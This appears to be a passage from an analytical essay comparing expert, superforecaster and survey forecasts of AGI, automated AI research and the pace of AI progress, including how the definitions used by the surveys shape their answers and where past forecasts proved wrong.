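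Those researchers have seen the largest changes since. When the participants answered, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share at more than 90 percent in November 2026 and argues that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of AI research entirely. It also reports that OpenAI's research organisation was by then using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. This is not yet automated AI research, because execution does not include choosing what to investigate, but participants in December 2024 could not have known about any of it.

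A survey from October 2026 is more recent but much weaker. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about several milestones, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 48 percent thought that AI capable of improving itself with little human help already existed or would exist within two years. About 47 percent thought the same of AGI, which Cybernews defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

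Taken at face value, these answers imply almost no gap between self-improving AI and general ability. But under the survey's definition, an AI is self-improving if it merely contributes to a better version of itself that can continue the process. A participant could reasonably say that Claude already does this, even though Anthropic still needs its researchers.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

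The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). It scores their predictions over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The institute's panel answered a question about AGI in April and May 2026, and the institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

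The panel defines AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that outperformed nearly all accountants, programmers and architects would not qualify if good trial lawyers were still better.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Because the dates depend on that assumption, someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI only a 40 percent chance by 2050, which is half of the 80 percent.

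The three-year difference between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the uncertainty in both forecasts. Participants in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, by 2042. The institute's experts gave a later date, even though their question left out physical work, which should make the date earlier. The requirement to beat the 90th percentile and the choice of experts may each explain part of this difference. Whatever the reason, subtracting one survey's date from another's is a poor way to estimate the gap.

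The panel's AGI is close to what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI, but its dates are much later than that group's. Most of the experts who chose 2050 may not believe that OpenAI will meet its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the 22 years between the two dates may not be the interval they expect. To find out that interval, a survey would have to ask when they would expect AGI if OpenAI did meet its goal.

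### Six years of progress in two

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a conditional question of this kind: how likely was the pace of AI progress to triple, compressing six years of progress into two? AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20 percent and superforecasters at 8 percent. The estimate was 18 percent on the condition that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects.

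The 18 percent presumably comes from the superforecasters, because the experts had already given 20 percent without the condition, and the condition makes rapid progress more likely, so it should have raised their estimate. If so, the superforecasters think AI with strong research skills would more than double the chance of a tripled pace, but still consider such a pace unlikely.

This differs greatly from the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, in which a superhuman AI researcher speeds up progress 25-fold. The two forecasts can both be right, because completing month-long projects is an easier milestone than superhuman research. But a forecaster who doubts that AI would triple the pace of progress even once it can complete such projects probably expects weak links to remain, and has little reason to expect automated organisations soon afterwards.

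METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace was about twice its earlier one, which gives some reason to think 8 percent was too low. But the estimate covers only one company, and compressing six years into two would require triple the pace for two full years.

The two groups may have differed because the experts knew more about AI or because people who specialise in AI are inclined to expect more of it. People with similar expertise also disagree with one another. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 disagreed widely about how soon AI would take over their work, although they were all describing the same job. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

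According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI progress could plausibly slow or stop by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report does not choose between these possibilities.

### Where forecasters have been wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Some forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys also seem too slow. In 2023, participants expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Clark's examples include a Google model that solved 13 open problems. Solving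 an Olympiad problem is easier than proving something new, but publishable theorems no longer look 20 years further away than a bestselling novel.

However, Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in both 2016 and 2023. The 2023 participants evidently thought that their predecessors had been too optimistic about these tasks, though the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier over the same period.

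The recent underestimates also concern benchmarks much more than adoption. Laboratories can raise test scores without waiting for hospitals or insurers to change how they work. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting an effect of AI on profit stayed flat while the scores rose steeply. Few adoption forecasts are old enough to check, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

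Correcting for these errors could make the interval longer. Suppose a forecaster expects automated AI research in 2035 and insurance companies without human workers in 2045. After seeing surprising benchmark results, she moves the first date to 2029. If she thinks insurers are held back mainly by contracts, regulators and old computer systems, she might move the second date only to 2043, which would lengthen her interval from 10 years to 14. If she thinks insurers are waiting for AI that makes fewer mistakes, she should move both dates by about the same amount, and the interval would stay at about 10 years.
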